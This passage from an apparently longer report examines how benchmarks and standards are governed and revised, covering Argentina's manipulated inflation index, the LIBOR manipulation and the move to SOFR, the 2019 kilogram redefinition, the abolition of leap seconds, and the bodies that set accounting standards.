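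The other four countries served as a control, because if supermarket websites were a bad guide to inflation, the online and official figures should have disagreed there too. They matched closely on average. In Chile, annual inflation was 3.00% online and 3.19% in the official data. In Venezuela, where the government also controlled many prices, it was 27.43% online and 29.38% in the official data. In Argentina, it was 20.14% online and 8.38% in the official data. Over the whole period, Argentina's online index more than doubled while its official index rose 35%.

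Cavallo then tried to explain the gap without manipulation:

- The supermarket might have been unusual, so he repeated the exercise with a small online-only shop for richer customers. Its prices also rose much faster than the official index.
- INDEC might have been pricing goods under price controls. Cavallo could identify 597 of these from labels on the website, and over time their prices rose about as fast as the others.
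- His method might have differed from INDEC's. He therefore priced a basic food basket of 45 goods whose exact contents INDEC had published. It rose 91%, against 31% in the official version.

A more specific sign of trouble came in March 2008, when farmers blocked roads to protest an export tax and food ran short. Online food prices jumped and later fell back, but INDEC's reported price for its food basket hardly changed.

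The official series still rose and fell at the same times as the online one, and dividing the online inflation rate by three reproduced it very well. Cavallo inferred that someone was scaling down the final number, which only a handful of people saw, instead of falsifying thousands of individual prices. This is plausible, but the good fit doesn't prove it, because other ways of lowering the figures could produce a similar series. The evidence that the figures were too low is much stronger than the evidence about how INDEC lowered them.

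The error also affected other statistics. The poverty rate was 25.9% when calculated with online food prices, compared with the official 9.9%. Cavallo used the online index to adjust for inflation and estimated that the economy grew by 0.5% in the year to March 2011, while the official figure was about 10%.

### Censure and repair

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) requires its members to supply accurate data. In 2012, its executive board regretted "the absence of progress" on Argentina's price index (IMF, 2012). A year later, it issued a declaration of censure, its first over a country's data (IMF, 2013). The censure had little immediate effect, and in December 2013 the board noted that Argentina still had not adopted the measures it had asked for. Argentina introduced a new national index in 2014, but private estimates remained higher.

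An election led to the index's repair. Mauricio Macri became president in December 2015 and put INDEC under Jorge Todesca, an economist whom the previous government had fined for his inflation estimates. INDEC suspended the index for about half a year to rebuild it, and referred users to the indexes of the city of Buenos Aires and the province of San Luis. It resumed publication in June 2016, and the IMF lifted its censure that November. Cavallo's website, Inflación Verdadera, stopped publishing an Argentine index in February 2018.

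Nobody has repaired the break in Argentina's price index. INDEC tells users to treat its figures from January 2007 to December 2015 with reservations, and anyone who needs a long series has to use another source for those years. This is worse than the ordinary break between an old basket and a new one, because INDEC had no unmanipulated old version to run alongside the new one.

Argentina also revised its GDP figures, which led to years of litigation. In its debt restructurings of 2005 and 2010, it had issued securities that paid out only if GDP and its growth exceeded a table of reference figures in 1993 prices. In March 2014 Argentina switched to 2004 prices and stopped publishing the old series. The securities had a clause for adjusting the table after such a change, but Argentina and the holders disagreed about whether to adjust it once or every year.

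An English judge sided with the investors and ordered Argentina to pay €1.33 billion plus interest for 2013 alone, as 39 Essex Chambers' *Commercial Court rules in favour of holders of GDP-linked securities* (2023) reports. The Court of Appeal later agreed. In March 2026 the investors claimed about €1.6 billion more for three later years. The contracts allowed for a revision but did not specify clearly enough how to link the old and new figures.

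### The postponed index of 2026

The rebuilt index still used weights from a 2004–2005 household survey. Fortune's *Argentina's 5 straight months of surging inflation undercount the severity, economists say* (2026) notes that cigarettes, newspapers, DVDs and landline phones are important parts of the basket. In October 2025, INDEC announced it would switch to weights from a 2017–2018 survey, starting with the figures for January 2026.

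On February 2, eight days before those figures were due, INDEC head Marco Lavagna resigned. Within hours, economy minister Luis Caputo postponed the new index until "the disinflation process is consolidated" and gave no date, according to MercoPress (2026). Inflation had been rising slowly for months, and reducing it was President Javier Milei's main achievement.

According to the Buenos Aires Times' *Argentina shelves inflation revamp after statistics chief quits*, Caputo argued that the change would make almost no difference and that making it then could lead to speculation about manipulation. The second argument is weak because some forecasters expected the new weights to raise measured inflation, and people rarely suspect a government of manipulation when it publishes worse numbers about itself. Overruling a published timetable was far more likely to cause distrust. The American Statistical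 Association's *LinkedIn post on Argentina CPI situation* (2026) called the decision interference and pointed out that the method had been ready for over a year.

Caputo had a better case on the size of the effect. The consultancy Qualy recalculated inflation with the newer weights, which count services such as electricity more heavily. Prices for these services rose quickly as Milei cut subsidies. Carrillo (2026), in *La inflación acumulada con Milei sería 15 puntos mayor*, reports that prices rose 344.3% from December 2023 to July 2026 on the new weights and 328.8% on the official ones. This gap of 15.5 points means that the price level was 3.6% higher on the new weights, or roughly 0.1 percentage points of extra inflation a month. By the end of the manipulation that Cavallo measured, the online price level was at least 48% above the official one.

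Carrillo's headline also wrongly attributes the whole gap to the government's intervention. INDEC had planned to use the new weights from January 2026, so the postponement can explain only the part of the gap that arose from then on.

Outsiders can make this calculation because INDEC still publishes credible prices for the index's components. *Inflación actualizada* (2026), an independent index, uses INDEC's prices and changes only the weights. After 2007 nobody could have corrected the official index this way, because INDEC's numbers were false. The 2026 dispute is therefore about political control over when to revise, and there is no sign that anyone has falsified the data.

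The government has since admitted that some methods need updating. In September its spokesman, Adrián Ravier, ruled out changes while the economy was stabilizing and an election was approaching, according to El Cordillerano's *Tras las críticas de Milei al INDEC, el Gobierno descartó cambios* (2026). There will nearly always be an election or an economic problem to wait for, so the same reasoning could justify delaying changes indefinitely. In November the cabinet chief, Diego Santilli, told the Senate that the current index was robust and that INDEC's internal technical reports were not public documents, according to Diario Jornada's *Santilli defendió la metodología del INdEC para medir la inflación* (2026).

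The 2016 repair brought in honest staff and a sound index, but it left INDEC under the government's control. The IMF's agreement with Argentina had called for a new index by December 2025. The IMF's *Staff Report for the 2026 Article IV Consultation* (2026) criticized the "prolonged delay" and recommended more independence for INDEC, but in May 2026 the IMF's board released another $1 billion of its loan anyway. As a lender, the IMF has many other goals, so it is poorly suited to protecting a price index.

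### How a bank could move LIBOR

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was meant to measure what large banks paid to borrow from each other. Lenders used it to set interest on mortgages, company loans and derivatives, which are contracts whose payments depend on another price or rate. By 2012 at least $300 trillion of contracts referred to it. The British Bankers' Association, the banks' own trade body, had run it since 1986.

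Every morning, each bank on the LIBOR panel estimated the rate at which it could borrow from other banks just before 11 a.m. The estimates didn't have to match any actual loan. For each currency and length of loan, LIBOR was a trimmed mean, the average of the estimates left after dropping the highest and lowest quarters.

Trimming limits the effect of a false estimate but doesn't remove it. Suppose eight banks submit these rates, in percent:

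3.00, 3.01, 3.02, 3.03, 3.05, 3.06, 3.08, 3.10

The two lowest and two highest drop out, and the middle four average 3.04. Now the bank that submitted 3.06 lowers its estimate to 2.95. The calculation discards the false number, but 3.01 moves into the middle group to fill the gap:

(3.01 + 3.02 + 3.03 + 3.05) / 4 = 3.0275

LIBOR falls by 0.0125 percentage points. A trader at that bank who owes three months of interest at LIBOR on $10 billion of contracts saves about $312,500. The real dollar panel had 16 banks for most of this period, so one bank had less influence than in this example, but traders often held positions much larger than $10 billion.

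A bank whose submission was already among the lowest couldn't pull the rate down further by itself, so traders asked colleagues at other banks, or the brokers who advised them, to help. At Barclays alone, regulators found at least 257 requests from traders for particular submissions between 2005 and 2009, covering LIBOR and its euro counterpart, Euribor.

Banks had another reason to submit low numbers during the financial crisis. The association published each bank's estimate every day, and markets could take a high estimate as a sign that other banks considered that bank risky. Managers at Barclays instructed staff to keep the bank's estimates down to avoid attention. Publishing the estimates gave banks a motive to manipulate them, although publication usually makes manipulation harder.

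### Why it took four years to prove

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2008 that bankers doubted LIBOR, and in May it published an analysis showing that several banks' estimates looked too low given the price of insurance against their default. That spring, a Barclays employee told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that the bank's submissions weren't honest. In June, Timothy Geithner, who then ran the New York Fed, sent the Bank of England a list of suggested reforms.

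The Bank of England could pass these on, but the British Bankers' Association decided on revisions through a committee of bankers that met in private. After a consultation in 2008, the association kept the method almost unchanged. Banks had captured the rate through their daily submissions, and the capture survived because the association that revised the method belonged to the banks being measured. AI leaderboards that depend on the companies they rank have the same problem.

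Outside data were much less decisive for LIBOR than for Argentina's price index. Anyone could look up the price of milk on a supermarket's website, but in 2008 banks had almost stopped lending to each other for more than a few days, so there was often no true rate to compare with LIBOR. In October 2008 the IMF concluded that dollar LIBOR still seemed accurate. The proof came from emails and chat messages that regulators could force banks to hand over. In some, traders ask for a lower rate and thank the person who submits it, which is the evidence of intent that Carpenter and Moss require.

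The penalties started in June 2012, when Barclays agreed to pay about $450 million to American and British authorities. The bank's chief executive resigned within a week. UBS paid $1.5 billion that December, and Deutsche Bank paid $2.5 billion in 2015. Penalties for all banks totaled about $9 billion.

Convicting individuals proved harder. In 2022 an American appeals court threw out the convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders because prosecutors had not shown that the submissions were false. Each submission estimated the rate at which a bank could borrow, and a bank could plausibly have borrowed at several slightly different rates. In 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the conviction of Tom Hayes, the best-known LIBOR trader, because the judge had wrongly told the jury that an estimate influenced by trading positions could never be genuine. A vague definition makes a measure easier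 to manipulate and also makes manipulation harder to punish, so these rulings don't show that the banks behaved well.

### The IOSCO principles

In July 2013 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's financial market regulators, published 19 Principles for Financial Benchmarks. They place responsibility on the administrator, the body that runs a benchmark. Four sets of requirements bear directly on revision:

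- On conflicts of interest, the administrator must disclose and manage its conflicts and have a separate oversight function review the benchmark's definition and method. If the conflict comes from who owns the administrator, the overseers must be independent and chosen to counterbalance it.
- Before changing the method, the administrator must have defined what counts as a material change. It must publish its reasons, say exactly what will change and when, and leave users enough time to comment. It then publishes the comments and its reply, apart from any comments sent in confidence.
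- The administrator needs a written plan for the benchmark's end, including how to choose a replacement and whether to run both for a while. It should encourage users to write a fallback rate into their contracts.
- An independent auditor must periodically check whether the administrator follows its own rules. The administrator must keep records for five years, including the reasons for any use of judgment, so that the auditor has something to check.

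Although IOSCO exempted official statistics such as inflation, its rules on changing a benchmark would have helped in Argentina too. A minister could still have postponed the new index, but INDEC would have had to publish the technical case for and against, which Santilli refused to do.

The principles are weaker on enforcement. They aren't law, and the administrator chooses and pays its auditor, who may be an employee if conflicts of interest are minor. A 2016 European Union regulation made many of the requirements binding and gave public supervisors the power to check compliance and impose fines. Consultation also favors those with the resources to respond. A bank can assign staff to a long technical paper, while someone with a mortgage tied to LIBOR probably won't know the paper exists.

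Britain had already begun to reform LIBOR on similar lines. In September 2012 Martin Wheatley, a senior regulator, recommended that the banks' association stop running LIBOR and that regulators supervise the submissions. He also proposed delaying publication of individual banks' estimates by three months, so that banks would have less reason to submit estimates that made them look healthy. A subsidiary of the exchange company ICE took over as administrator in 2014.

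### Replacing LIBOR and carrying over old contracts

IOSCO wanted benchmarks to rest on data from an active market. Better governance couldn't produce that data for LIBOR, because banks now rarely borrowed from each other in the way it assumed. In July 2017 Andrew Bailey, who then led Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, gave the example of one combination of currency and loan length. About a dozen banks submitted an estimate for it every working day, but in all of 2016 they had made only 15 loans that might qualify. He announced that after 2021 his agency would no longer press banks to submit estimates.

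In the United States, the Federal Reserve had convened a committee in 2014 to find an alternative to LIBOR. Its first members were mostly large banks, including several from the LIBOR panel, which was a clear conflict of interest. But the Fed set the committee's task, and the committee consulted the public on its options and took advice from a group of investors and borrowers. It narrowed the choice to two overnight rates based on actual transactions, and in June 2017 it chose the one that became the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), which measures the cost of borrowing cash overnight against US government bonds.

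The New York Fed has published SOFR since April 2018. SOFR is the median rate, weighted by loan size, on loans that totaled about $800 billion a day when publication began. A bank could move LIBOR by submitting one false number, but to move SOFR it would have to make an enormous volume of real trades at bad prices.

The new rate wasn't equivalent to the old one. SOFR is usually lower, because lenders hold safe collateral and get their money back the next day. Simply swapping the names in old contracts would have cut borrowers' payments at lenders' expense. The derivatives industry's trade association, ISDA, consulted its market on how to prevent this, and settled on adding the median difference between the two rates over the previous five years. For three-month dollar LIBOR this came to 0.26161 percentage points. A company that had been paying LIBOR plus 2% would then pay:

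SOFR + 0.26161% + 2%

This is a form of linking, with five years of overlap instead of one month. The simplest alternative was to use the gap between the two rates on the day of the switch. That would have matched current rates better, but a temporary market shock could have distorted payments for the rest of a 30-year contract, and anyone able to move LIBOR that day would have had a strong incentive to do so. A five-year median largely ignores brief spikes like the one in March 2020. It was still a compromise, because the typical gap over five years might not be right for the next twenty.

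More than 15,000 firms signed ISDA's protocol, which put the new fallback into their existing derivatives contracts all at once. Many loans and bonds were harder to change because doing so could require the consent of every investor. Congress passed a law in March 2022 that moved contracts without a workable fallback to SOFR plus the same fixed spreads, and protected those who followed it from lawsuits. Consumer loans reached the full spread gradually over a year. Nobody had done the same for British pension schemes tied to the Retail Prices Index.

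Britain's regulator gave remaining contracts more time by requiring ICE to keep publishing some LIBOR rates without submissions from banks. These "synthetic" rates were calculated as a market rate plus the fixed spread, and new contracts generally couldn't use them. The last bank panel stopped submitting dollar estimates in June 2023, and the last synthetic rate ended in September 2024, more than 16 years after the first newspaper reports.

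## How the units of measurement were redefined

The international system of units has a much better record than LIBOR or Argentina's price index. Its biggest revision took effect on May 20, 2019, when the definition of the kilogram changed from the mass of a metal cylinder near Paris to a quantity derived from a constant of nature. Hardly anyone outside a laboratory noticed the change. But the same institutions needed more than twenty years to deal with the leap second, an occasional one-second adjustment to the world's clocks.

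### Who decides under the Metre Convention

Seventeen states signed the Metre Convention in Paris in 1875. The treaty gives the final say to the General Conference on Weights and Measures, made up of delegates from the member states. Each state has one vote, and the conference must meet at least once every six years, according to the treaty extracts in BIPM's *28th meeting of the CGPM* (2026). In mid-2025 there were 64 member states.

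The conference elects the 18 members of the International Committee for Weights and Measures, each from a different country. Most have made their careers in national measurement laboratories, and they serve as individual experts, not government representatives. The committee prepares the resolutions that the conference votes on. Consultative committees advise it on fields such as mass or time. Their members are mainly national laboratories that do research in the field, and companies have no vote at any level.

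The permanent staff work at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM, from its French name) in Sèvres, outside Paris. The committee supervises the bureau and appoints its director. Member states pay for it in shares based on the United Nations' scale of contributions, and the conference sets the total for four years at a time.

A large state could still cause trouble by not paying. In June 2025 one of the largest contributors had not yet paid for the year, according to the committee's minutes from the BIPM, and the auditor had asked what would happen if a major member defaulted. The director pointed to the bureau's reserves. At the end of 2024 it held €6.7 million in reserves, about half a year's contributions, plus €4.5 million in other cash. States that fall far behind can lose their right to take part, so withholding money can also reduce their influence.

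No court can overturn the conference's decisions, but the conference can't force anyone to apply them. Countries write the definitions into their own law. The EU, for example, amended its directive on units in July 2019, two months after the new definition of the kilogram took effect.

The procedures have been surprisingly informal. In March 2026, the committee consulted governments on draft rules of procedure, and none had questions or comments. The conference adopted formal rules only that October. Few governments pay close attention to this work, so the laboratories do most of it.

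### A kilogram that nobody could check

From 1889 the kilogram was the mass of one cylinder of platinum and iridium, the International Prototype, which the bureau kept in a vault at Sèvres with six official copies. Countries periodically sent their own copies back for comparison. Over about a century, the copies gained roughly 50 micrograms on average relative to the prototype.

Nobody could tell whether the copies had become heavier or the prototype lighter. By definition the prototype weighed exactly one kilogram, so any change in it would appear as a change in everything else. Scientists wanted a definition that any well-equipped laboratory could use, based on something that doesn't change. They chose Planck's constant, written h, which relates the energy of light to its frequency.

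One way to connect h to a mass is the Kibble balance. It works in two steps:

1. A coil hangs in a magnetic field, and a current I through the coil holds up a mass m. The magnetic force equals the weight, so mg = BLI, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, B is the strength of the field and L is the length of the wire.
2. The coil then moves through the same field at speed v, which produces a voltage U = BLv.

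B and L are very difficult to measure accurately, but dividing one equation by the other removes them:

mgv = UI

Quantum effects allow physicists to measure voltage and resistance in terms of h, the charge of the electron and a frequency. The electron's charge cancels out of UI, which leaves h multiplied by a number A that depends only on frequencies and whole numbers. The result is:

m = A × h / (gv)

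Before 2019, laboratories put a known mass on a Kibble balance to measure the Planck constant, h. The value of h has been fixed since then, so laboratories now use the balance to measure mass.

The other method counts the atoms in a nearly perfect one-kilogram sphere of very pure silicon. This gives the number of atoms in a mole, which physicists can convert to h very accurately. The two methods have almost no sources of error in common, so agreement between them is strong evidence that both are right.

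### The conditions and the postponements

The conference (CGPM) encouraged laboratories in 1999 to work towards a new definition and described the necessary research in 2007, according to a 2014 CGPM resolution.

In 2005 five leading metrologists proposed redefining the kilogram immediately, even though the two methods then disagreed by about one part in a million. Many mass specialists thought this was reckless. The consultative committee for mass responded with a list of conditions, which it tightened over the following years. By 2013 it required that:

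- at least three independent experiments, covering both methods, measure h with an uncertainty of no more than 50 parts per billion, and at least one with no more than 20;
- the results agree at the 95% confidence level;
- laboratories compare the masses used in these experiments as directly as possible with the International Prototype;
- laboratories test the procedures for using the new definition in practice.

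One part per billion of a kilogram is one microgram, so the limits correspond to 50 and 20 micrograms.

At the 2011 conference, the states endorsed the plan to use h but did not adopt it. The best result from a Kibble balance differed from the best silicon result by about 180 parts per billion, nearly four times their combined uncertainty. In 2014 the conference postponed the change again because the data were not robust enough, and aimed for 2018.

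The condition about the prototype helped catch an error. When the bureau took the prototype out of its vault in 2014, it found that its working standards were off by 35 micrograms, which had affected the calibrations it supplied to other laboratories. Laboratories corrected their measurements of h for this error. If the conference had gone ahead in 2011, it would have built the error into the new definition.

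### How strictly the agreement condition was met

A task group of CODATA, an international committee on scientific data, calculated the final value of h. It accepted only results that a journal had accepted by July 1, 2017. These were the three most precise, along with the value it settled on:

| Experiment | Method | h (10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds) | Uncertainty (parts per billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, United States | Kibble balance | 6.626069934 | 13 |
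| NRC, Canada | Kibble balance | 6.626070133 | 9 |
| International Avogadro Coordination | Silicon sphere | 6.626070405 | 12 |
| Final value | All accepted results | 6.62607015 | 10 |

The experiments easily met the limits on uncertainty but not the agreement condition. The American and silicon results differ by 71 parts per billion. Their combined uncertainty is √(13² + 12²), or about 18, so they are four standard uncertainties apart, while agreement at the 95% level would allow about two.

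CODATA dealt with this by multiplying the uncertainties of all the measurements of h by 1.7, which made the results statistically compatible. This is a common way to handle conflicting data, and it is honest because it widens the final uncertainty. But it doesn't explain why the results conflicted, and at least one experiment probably had an error that nobody had found.

The mass committee recommended going ahead anyway. It asked laboratories to use a common value for the kilogram until their results agreed better. This was sensible because 71 micrograms is well below the error of 500 micrograms allowed for a one-kilogram weight of the highest commercial class. Another postponement would have taken years and made a difference to almost no users.

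But the committee had both written the conditions and judged whether a near miss was good enough. It published the data and the factor of 1.7, so outsiders could see what it had done, but there was no independent body to object. This arrangement would have been a serious weakness if the result had been worth billions to someone.

On November 16, 2018, the states at the conference in Versailles voted unanimously for the change, which took effect six months later. It also redefined the ampere, the kelvin and the mole in terms of fixed constants.

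### Keeping the kilogram the same size

The conference could in principle have fixed h at any number, and its choice determined how heavy a kilogram would be. It chose the value that laboratories had measured using masses traced to the old prototype, so the prototype still weighed one kilogram on the day of the change, to within about 10 micrograms. If the conference had used the American result alone, every measured mass would have shifted by about 33 micrograms per kilogram.

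The redefinition of the kilogram linked the new unit to the old one, much as BLS links an old and a new basket by pricing both in the same month. It also gave laboratories a fixed reference for later measurements. A laboratory in 2060 will be able to measure a mass against the same Planck constant, h, that laboratories use today, whereas a statistician who suspects an error in an old basket can't go back and price it again. AI evaluation has no natural constant that could serve as such a reference.

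The transition was less smooth for the volt. In 1990, electrical laboratories adopted agreed values for the two quantum effects they used to measure voltage and resistance, because the official definition was too difficult to apply accurately. By 2019, better measurements had shown that these values were slightly off. Adopting the exact constants raised every measured voltage by about 0.107 parts per million, so a 10-volt standard now read about one microvolt higher. Measured resistances changed by only about a sixth as much.

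Most users couldn't detect the 2019 step in the electrical units, but national laboratories and makers of precision instruments could, and they received instructions in advance. The equivalent step in the United States in 1990 was 9.3 parts per million, almost 90 times as large. A small, announced step in 2019 was better than the alternative, which was for the electrical laboratories to keep using units that differed slightly from everyone else's.

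The experiments continued to disagree after 2019. If each laboratory had used its own balance or sphere to calibrate weights, a kilogram certified in one country could have differed noticeably from one certified in another. Since February 2021, laboratories have instead used a "consensus value", which averages the results of three comparisons. If a new comparison is 15 micrograms higher than the one it replaces, the average moves by only 5 micrograms.

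The first consensus value put the old prototype 2 micrograms below a kilogram, and the second, from March 2023, put it 7 micrograms below. Both values had an uncertainty of 20 micrograms, twice the prototype's uncertainty on the day of the redefinition. In practice the kilogram still depends on an agreement between laboratories, although in theory each laboratory could work from the Planck constant alone.

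The bureau plans for laboratories to eventually work independently, but only a few can realize the definition. In March 2026 its director told the committee that it was difficult to know how many countries would maintain the necessary equipment in the long term, according to BIPM minutes. With too few independent experiments, an error shared by all of them would be much harder to find.

### Would anyone gain from a different kilogram?

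One persuasive explanation for this good record is that nobody had a reason to cheat. The old prototype's apparent drift of 50 micrograms in a century would change the weight of all the gold mined in a year, about 3,600 tonnes, by roughly 180 grams. Buyers and sellers also use the same kilogram, so they would soon adjust the price. By contrast, even a small error in the American price index could move about $1 billion.

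Some people had a stake in the result, though it was mostly professional. Laboratories had spent decades and large budgets on competing methods, and each wanted its own method to prove accurate. David Newell, who chaired the CODATA task group, had worked on the Kibble balance at NIST, whose result was the lowest of the three in the table. The final value was not especially close to his laboratory's. The task group combined all the results by a published statistical method, which left him little room to favor any one result.

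The rules also required laboratories in several countries to obtain the same answer by different methods, and the laboratories published enough detail for rivals to look for mistakes. These safeguards protect well against error and wishful thinking. We can't tell from the kilogram whether they would also have held up against a government or an industry with a lot to gain, because none tried to influence the result.

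### The dispute over leap seconds

Leap seconds are a better test, because countries had different interests. Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the basis of official time almost everywhere, runs on atomic clocks. The Earth's rotation is slightly irregular, so atomic time gradually drifts from time measured by the Sun and stars. Since 1972, timekeepers have kept the gap below 0.9 seconds by adding a second to UTC when needed. They have done this 27 times, most recently at the end of 2016.

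The extra second keeps clocks aligned with the Earth's rotation, but it interrupts the continuous count of seconds that computers depend on. One minute has 61 seconds, and software that isn't prepared for this may crash. AiSeek's *General Conference on Weights and Measures votes to abolish leap seconds* (2026) lists failures at Reddit and LinkedIn in 2012 and at the internet company Cloudflare during a later adjustment. Google avoids the jump by running its clocks slightly slow for a day, so they differ from official time for part of that day.

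Abolishing leap seconds would also affect countries differently. The American GPS satellites use a continuous time scale internally, while GLONASS, the Russian navigation system, has leap seconds built in. GLONASS would need a major update, according to UTS's *It's time-out for leap seconds*. Britain opposed abolition for years because it wanted to keep official time tied to the Sun. Some astronomers had software that assumed official time would stay within a second of solar time.

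For a long time the decision on whether to end leap seconds belonged to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that regulates radio time signals. The United States and others pushed it to end them, but the ITU seeks consensus and postponed the decision in 2012 and again in 2015. Each delay favored the countries that wanted to keep leap seconds.

In 2022, the General Conference voted to raise the permitted gap between UTC and the Earth's rotation no later than 2035. Patrizia Tavella, the head of the bureau's time department, said that Russia voted against "not on principle" but because it wanted to wait until 2040, according to Prothom Alo's *Global timekeepers vote to scrap leap second by 2035*. Other countries wanted to act by 2025 or 2030, and Belarus abstained. Russia had no veto because the conference can decide by majority, but the compromise date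 gave it most of the extra time it wanted.

In BIPM's *Resolution 4 of the 27th CGPM (2022)* (2022), the conference also asked the International Committee to consult the ITU and propose a new limit that would keep UTC continuous for at least a century. In 2023 the ITU endorsed the plan and gave radio stations until 2040 to update their signals if necessary. A task group then consulted users and worked with the scientists who monitor the Earth's rotation.

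### Why the date moved from 2035 to 2027

Meanwhile, the Earth had been spinning faster, so timekeepers might have to remove a second, called a negative leap second, for the first time. Experts at a 2025 workshop cited by Schuman estimated a 30% chance of this happening by 2035. Industry tests showed that most commercial equipment couldn't handle a negative leap second correctly. Preparing for one might cost about as much as preparing computers for the year 2000.

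The committee discussed two new limits in June 2025. A gap of 100 seconds would keep UTC continuous for about a century, and a gap of one hour would do so for about a millennium. The committee chose the one-hour limit, and early in 2026 it also moved the proposed date to May 20, 2027, because most governments wanted to act as fast as possible.

On October 15, 2026, the conference in effect abolished leap seconds, with a majority of member states in favor (钟, 2026, *国际计量局通过决议*). From May 2027, timekeepers will make no more one-second corrections and will correct the gap between atomic time and the Earth's rotation only when it reaches an hour. Estimates of how long that will take range from hundreds of years in Scientific American to more than 3,000 in 钟's report.

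Russia and others wanted a long transition, and it was cut by eight years. The cut is less harsh than it looks, because clocks won't do anything unusual on May 20, 2027. A system that assumes a gap of less than a second will have a problem only when the gap exceeds that, which could take years. Noël Dimarcq, the president of the time committee, says satellite navigation systems can work for decades without an update.

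The users who wanted continuous time had strong leverage because they could stop using UTC. At the June 2025 meeting, Dimarcq warned that industry might bypass UTC if the conference delayed. Martin Milton, the bureau's director at the time, said that if the bureau removed a second, many users would look for another timing system and national laboratories would lose their role in providing the world's time.

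Companies such as Google and Meta had campaigned for this outcome, but the evidence suggests that they did not capture the decision. The risk to equipment was real, the companies argued their case publicly, and governments decided in an open vote after a long consultation. Still, Milton's warning shows how much influence large users can have over a reviser even when they have no vote.

Leap seconds stayed in use for decades after the problems they caused had become clear, because a minority could hold up the change. The bondholders' protection kept the Retail Prices Index in use in much the same way. The General Conference moved faster because no single country could block it. It also gave the losing side a long transition at first, and shortened it only when new evidence showed that waiting was more dangerous.

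### The planned redefinition of the second

The second is the next unit due for revision. Since 1967 scientists have defined it as 9,192,631,770 periods of the microwave radiation from a particular transition in caesium atoms. Optical clocks use light, which oscillates much faster than microwaves. *La seconde va être redéfinie d'ici 2030* (Ruher, 2026) reports that these clocks can be up to 100 times more accurate than caesium clocks. As with h, scientists would choose the new value to keep the second the same length, within the accuracy of the best caesium clocks.

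The harder problem is which atoms to use. Laboratories have built excellent clocks from strontium, ytterbium and several other elements, and no single one is best in every respect. The time committee is considering two options:

- Option 1 would base the second on a single transition in a single kind of atom, as the present definition does.
- Option 2 would combine several transitions into a weighted average.

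In one version of Option 2, the second would depend on a weighted geometric mean of the frequencies:

N = ν₁^w₁ × ν₂^w₂ × ν₃^w₃ …

Here each ν is the frequency of one transition, each w is its weight, the weights add up to 1, and N is a fixed number. The weights would favor the most accurate clocks, and the committee could update them as clocks improved. This resembles a price index with a changing basket and would raise some of the same questions about who sets the weights and how often. A single transition would be simpler, but it would favor laboratories that already specialize in that atom and could become outdated if a better clock were developed.

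In 2022 the conference asked for a proposal by 2026 on which atom or group of atoms to use, aiming to adopt the definition in 2030. In June 2025 Dimarcq told the International Committee that the time committee hadn't agreed on which of the two options to choose, or on which atom to use under Option 1, and that a major decision in 2026 would be impossible. He hoped at least to publish a shortlist.

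The conference decided in October 2026 to continue preparing to redefine the second, according to AiSeek, and aims to present a new definition and a timetable at its next meeting in 2030. As with the kilogram, the committee has set mandatory criteria that must be met before the change, in this case by the new clocks. Dimarcq doubted that Option 2 would be ready by 2030, and said that users had no urgent need for a new second. The laboratories can therefore wait until their clocks meet all the criteria.

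## How accounting standards are set and defended

An accounting standard is a written rule for how companies measure and report their profits, assets and debts. Companies have a lot to gain from changes to these rules. A change usually doesn't affect how much cash a company has, but it can determine whether the company reports a profit or a loss, which affects its share price, loan terms and executives' bonuses.

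Stock options, which let employees buy shares later at a price fixed today, are a good example. Suppose a company earns $100 million before counting options and gives its staff options worth $40 million. The company has the same cash under either accounting standard, but it reports a profit of $60 million if options count as a cost and $100 million if they don't.

Two private boards write the accounting rules for most of the world's listed companies. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes them for American companies, and the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) in London writes them for companies in more than 140 jurisdictions, including the European Union. Politicians have tried several times to override both boards, sometimes successfully.

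### The boards and the foundations above them

After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress required companies that sold shares to the public to report their finances regularly in a standard format. Congress left the details to accountants (O'Reilly, *One Year Later*, 2025), whose professional committees wrote the rules until FASB took over in 1973.

The international board began as a committee, which professional bodies from nine countries set up in the same year. Its members served part-time and kept their jobs. Gadinis (2026) calls this early committee "a club" in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, which proposes copying the board's design for AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, wouldn't recognize the committee's rules unless the committee changed. In 2001 an independent board replaced it, with mostly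 full-time members who gave up their old jobs and drew salaries from a foundation.

The two boards now have similar structures but very different funding:

| | FASB | IASB |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | 7 | 14, falling to 10 by the end of 2028 |
| Term | Five years, renewable once | Five years, renewable up to ten in total |
| Votes needed to pass a standard | 4 of 7 | 9 of 14 |
| Who appoints members | Trustees of the Financial Accounting Foundation | Trustees of the IFRS Foundation |
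| Main income | Compulsory fee on listed companies | Voluntary contributions and licensing |
| Who makes the standards binding | The SEC | Each country or the EU |

The foundations separate the boards from the people who pay for them. Trustees raise the money and choose the boards' members, but don't vote on standards. In August 2026 the American foundation named Hillary Salo as FASB's next chair, nearly a year before she takes over (Cohn, 2026, *Hillary Salo named next FASB chair*). Neither the president nor the Senate has to approve such a choice.

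Board members have to cut their ties with former employers, but they keep the views they formed there. Salo used to be a partner at KPMG, and the current FASB chair, Richard Jones, was a partner at EY. Both firms are among the four largest audit firms. The boards also depend on people who still work in the industry. A committee of 14 outside experts answers questions about how to apply the IASB's standards and proposes small amendments. At the end of 2025, five of its members worked for audit firms and most of the others worked for companies that prepare accounts, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

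A Monitoring Board of public authorities has overseen the IASB's trustees since 2009. Its members include the SEC, the European Commission and the financial regulators of Japan, Britain and Brazil. It approves the trustees, who then choose the IASB's members, although Gadinis describes it as having a veto over the IASB's members themselves. The Monitoring Board's members have strong views about particular standards, but a regulator that wants an IASB that shares its views has to persuade its fellow regulators to approve different trustees and then wait for those trustees to fill vacancies.

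### A compulsory levy and voluntary contributions

FASB used to rely heavily on voluntary contributions, many of them from companies and audit firms with a stake in its decisions. The accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom led Congress to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, which replaced the contributions with a compulsory fee. Each listed company pays in proportion to its market value:

company's fee = total fee × (company's market value / market value of all companies that pay)

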